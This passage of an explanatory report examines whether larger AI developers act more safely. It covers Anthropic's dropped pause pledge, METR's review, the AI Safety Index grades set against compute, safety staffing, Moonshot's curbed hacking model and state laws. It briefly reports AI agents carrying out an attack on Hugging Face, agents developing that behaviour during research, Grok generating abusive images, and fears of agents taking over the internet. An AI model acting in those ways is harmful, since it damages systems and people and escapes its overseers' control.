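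In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

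The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The review may not have caused the change, but Anthropic did let an outside group read its private report and publish an awkward comparison, which many companies would have refused to do.

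### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A 2024 revision retained this promise but made the policy more flexible in other ways. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons.

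In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The third version of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now expects to delay development for safety if it has a significant lead and considers the risk of catastrophe high.

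The new condition fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the front-runner can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. It also resembles the exception for careless rivals that OpenAI had added to its framework ten months earlier. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a convincing commitment to go slower leads rivals to slow down too. An unconditional promise could have had that effect, but one that lapses when rivals are close gives them no reason to slow down.

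The promise also became more expensive to keep. In 2023, Anthropic's models were far from the highest thresholds, and the company spent less on compute that year than it now spends in two weeks. By 2026, a pause would have threatened tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Money can't be the whole explanation, because rivals had also grown stronger and governments hadn't imposed the common rules that Anthropic had hoped for. Still, the company gave up its most costly safety commitment around the time it might have started to matter.

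In its place, Anthropic publishes the risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal, archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal system for finding ways around the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match the combined work of the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty program. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and finished in October 2026. This is progress, and money and automation probably helped. It is also a different kind of commitment, because Anthropic can meet a research goal without delaying a model.

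### Pacing the frontier, alone and with others

In his September essay, Amodei calls for the industry to slow down but not stop. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had already signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

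| Step in the September essay | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic commits to this alone |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and its allies |

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises. METR's reviews show that such checks can be useful. But the only step Anthropic takes alone doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei's November essay goes further on law, proposing risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible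 nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Mowshowitz objects that, judging by the share filing, Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he credits the company with bold stands and a fairly strong safety culture, but argues that it can be the best available developer and still fall short of what the situation requires. He also criticises a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI law, which would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

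Amodei's position is consistent, whatever his motives. A developer that fears AI and also fears losing would want a rule that binds everyone and would refuse to slow down alone. But in Gan's model, one lab's restraint still lowers the risk, although by much less than a common rule would.

Anthropic could also slow down partially, by moving compute from capability research to serving customers or safety work. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a developer that paced itself would cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. Its revenue would still pay for its data centres, at least until rivals offered better models. Anthropic spent about four times as much on research computing as on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so it had plenty of room to shift compute this way. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, including the day Amodei called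 for a slowdown, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress there from accelerating further over the next year.

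## Nine AI developers compared

Much else changed as OpenAI and Anthropic grew, so their histories don't clearly show the effect of size. Comparing developers of different sizes at a single date avoids some of this problem. The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July 2026. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

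Five of the nine are American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

### How reviewers arrive at a grade

Seven outside experts on AI and its governance judged the companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

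The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. Existential safety, which concerns losing control of very capable AI, therefore has the same weight as information sharing.

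An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with pluses and minuses in between. The letter grades can be misleading when a score is near a boundary. Anthropic's 2.66 was just short of a B-, OpenAI's 2.28 of a C+, and xAI's 0.65 of a D-.

### Grades and computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five American developers had at the end of 2025, including rented chips. The table shows those estimates beside the grades.

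| Developer | Compute in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | No estimate | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No estimate | D- | 0.87 | F |
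| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No estimate | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No estimate | F | 0.33 | F |

The other four developers probably each had less compute than xAI, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists the five in the table as having the most. Funding totals would be a poor substitute for the missing compute figures, because Alibaba Cloud can draw on its parent's other businesses and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Mistral and Z.ai have to raise money for AI alone.

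The three developers with the most compute got the three best grades, and no developer outside the five got higher than a D-. But grades within the five ranged from C+ to F. xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, despite having the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100 chips. Anthropic came first with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. Developers may need a lot of money to get a good grade, but having it doesn't guarantee one.

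Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences. The four smaller developers are also the only ones that aren't American-owned, so an apparent effect of size could partly be an effect of nationality.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to judge how much of the parent company's computing power went to frontier AI, and settled on roughly half for each. The top four could therefore be in the wrong order. xAI's figure is more reliable because it draws on SpaceX's public filings, and xAI almost certainly had less compute than the top three.

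### The domain where everyone did badly

No developer got more than a D+ for existential safety, and six of the nine failed. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling AI at least as capable as people. These three scored higher than the rest because they had published more safety research and done more to support outside researchers.

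Money can pay for research and grants, but it can't buy a credible plan for controlling such systems, because nobody yet knows how to control them.

Lack of knowledge doesn't excuse every gap, however. None of the nine ran human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, such as planning an attack with a pathogen. Almost none had a truly independent group review its safety tests either, though the large developers could easily have paid for both the trials and the reviews.

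### Meta rose and xAI fell

The institute publishes the index twice a year, so readers can see whether grades improve as developers grow. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from a D to a D+ and from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh.

Meta and xAI were both rich and growing. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta's frontier compute quadrupled during 2025 and that xAI's tripled. By mid-2026, xAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for its own use, even after SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic. That was roughly three-quarters more than in December, and xAI's grade fell over the same period.

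Meta climbed two places in the rankings, largely because the two companies just above it dropped. If the December edition used the same grade boundaries, Meta's own score rose by only 0.02 to 0.32, while xAI's fell by at least 0.35.

The reviewers' reasons have little to do with money. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and run more tests, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and criticised the company over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated large numbers of sexual images of children. xAI may also have fallen partly because it did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

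Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its letter grade. Four got worse grades and three stayed the same. This is some evidence against the idea that growth makes developers safer, though the test also became somewhat harder. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

### Four companies weaken their promises to pause

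Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI are described earlier. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own.

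One reviewer thought that all the developers now allow themselves to apply their rules less strictly when competitors don't apply similar rules. This gives each company a reason to welcome a careless rival, or at least to cite one as justification. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* interprets the retreat as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

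Google and Meta could fund a long pause from their advertising income, yet they moved in the same direction as OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests fear of being overtaken mattered more than a shortage of cash.

It is harder to say whether their size made them more likely to retreat, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have never published a safety framework and so had no comparable promise to weaken. A company that weakens a safety promise can still be more careful than one that never made any.

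### What earns a good grade

The index's most serious weakness is that it rewards disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Large developers can employ people to write those reports and to answer a 35-question survey. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company completed that survey.

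If we leave out the information-sharing domain and average the letter grades in the other five, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places in the ranking, and they were practically tied anyway. The ranking may still partly reflect how much each developer publishes, because reviewers also relied on published documents when they graded risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

A better check is the current-harms domain, which depends more on standard tests of models' behaviour and on reported incidents.

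| Grade for current harms | Developers |
|---|---|
| B- | Anthropic |
| C | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| C- | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |
| D- | Meta, DeepSeek |
| F | xAI, Mistral |

The top three are still ahead, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only one step above two much smaller Chinese developers, both of which did better than Meta. So some of the large companies' advantage in the overall grades may come from paperwork. But this domain is biased against large companies, because a chatbot with more users will be involved in more tragedies and lawsuits even if each conversation is equally safe. The standard tests also provide little evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

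The publisher's views are another reason for caution. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) links to its announcement of a multimillion-dollar national campaign. Axios notes that several prominent reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute promotes, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support.

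These views probably lower every company's existential safety grade more than they change their ranking. They could favour companies whose leaders talk openly about extinction, but the benefit seems small. Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive signed the superintelligence statement, yet the company got a D for information sharing and an F for existential safety.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and run. Its business customers decide how to use its models and can add any safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because reviewers can't see the safeguards that customers add. But a customer who wants to misuse the model can leave them out, and a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework.

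A company can also have good policies and bad practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. OpenAI got the best marks for risk assessment, based on evidence up to June 3. Its own investigation later found that agents in its research environment had already developed the behaviour behind the July Hugging Face attack by that date. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the grades as averaged expert assessments, not audit results.

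### Counting the people who work on safety

Staff numbers might seem a more direct measure of safety effort than published policies. Olson (2026) made what she called "a rough estimate" of them in a March article for Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

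The average hides a huge difference between companies. Mentat cites reports that OpenAI had about 200 safety staff and xAI had two or three. OpenAI had just under three times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, but on these figures it had at least 65 times as many safety staff. If the figures are even roughly right, the size of a safety team depends much more on what a company's leaders want than on what they can afford.

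The figures are weak, though, because Olson's column doesn't define a safety role in a way others could check. The term could cover both people who study how models reason and people who remove abusive content, who do very different work. Depending on who is counted, OpenAI's safety staff could be a large department or a small team. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only 15 people at OpenAI, under language-model safety, and 40 at Anthropic, under interpretability.

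The companies could easily settle this by disclosing the size of their safety teams. When the institute's survey asked how many technical staff each team had, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic named several teams but not their sizes. Mentat also reports that, three days after Olson's column, OpenAI was said to be planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026. That would reduce the share of staff working on safety unless their number grew as fast.

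### A precaution at Moonshot

Some precautions don't need a large staff. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up that the index doesn't cover, released a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after deliberately making it worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did this as fears grew that more autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much more common.

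Moonshot had a particular reason to be careful because it planned to publish the model's weights, the files needed to run it. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Once the weights are public, it can do neither, so any precautions have to be built into the model itself.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. This was a sacrifice for a company that competes on measured ability, but the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

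In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of the decision frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that outsiders couldn't check the figures until the company published the weights, which it did on November 4. Outsiders can now also try to restore the missing skills with further training, and the value of the precaution depends on how hard that proves to be.

This decision shows that a developer with far less money than OpenAI or Google can take a precaution that reduces performance, though one decision by one company can't show that small developers are careful in general. Such precautions depend less on money than a large monitoring system does, but a company that is behind its rivals may find it harder to give up any ability.

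### Legal duties that begin at a certain size

Large developers may also look safer because the law requires more of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must publish a safety framework.

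New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

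A threshold makes sense because a start-up with 20 employees might otherwise spend much of its time on compliance, and the most dangerous models have so far come from companies with a lot of money. But the threshold also causes visible safety work to increase with company size, whatever the companies would have done voluntarily. The five developers in the index that have published safety frameworks are also the five with the most compute. The Future of Life Institute observes that they published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

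These laws don't fully explain the differences. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, well before any of the acts. Requiring developers to publish a framework also doesn't make the framework good, as xAI's D shows. Some small developers are regulated too. Chinese rules require safety assessments before release, and the institute thinks the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect those rules rather than the companies' own initiative. Mistral finished last even though it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

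If legal duties account for much of the difference between large and small developers, growth does lead companies to do more visible safety work, but only because the law requires more of large developers. The gap will probably widen in 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, since independent review raises a developer's score on the index. Tracking a developer as its revenue passed $500 million would be a better way to test the effect of money. If its safety work rose steadily with its income, wealth would be the likelier cause, but if it jumped at the threshold, the law would be.
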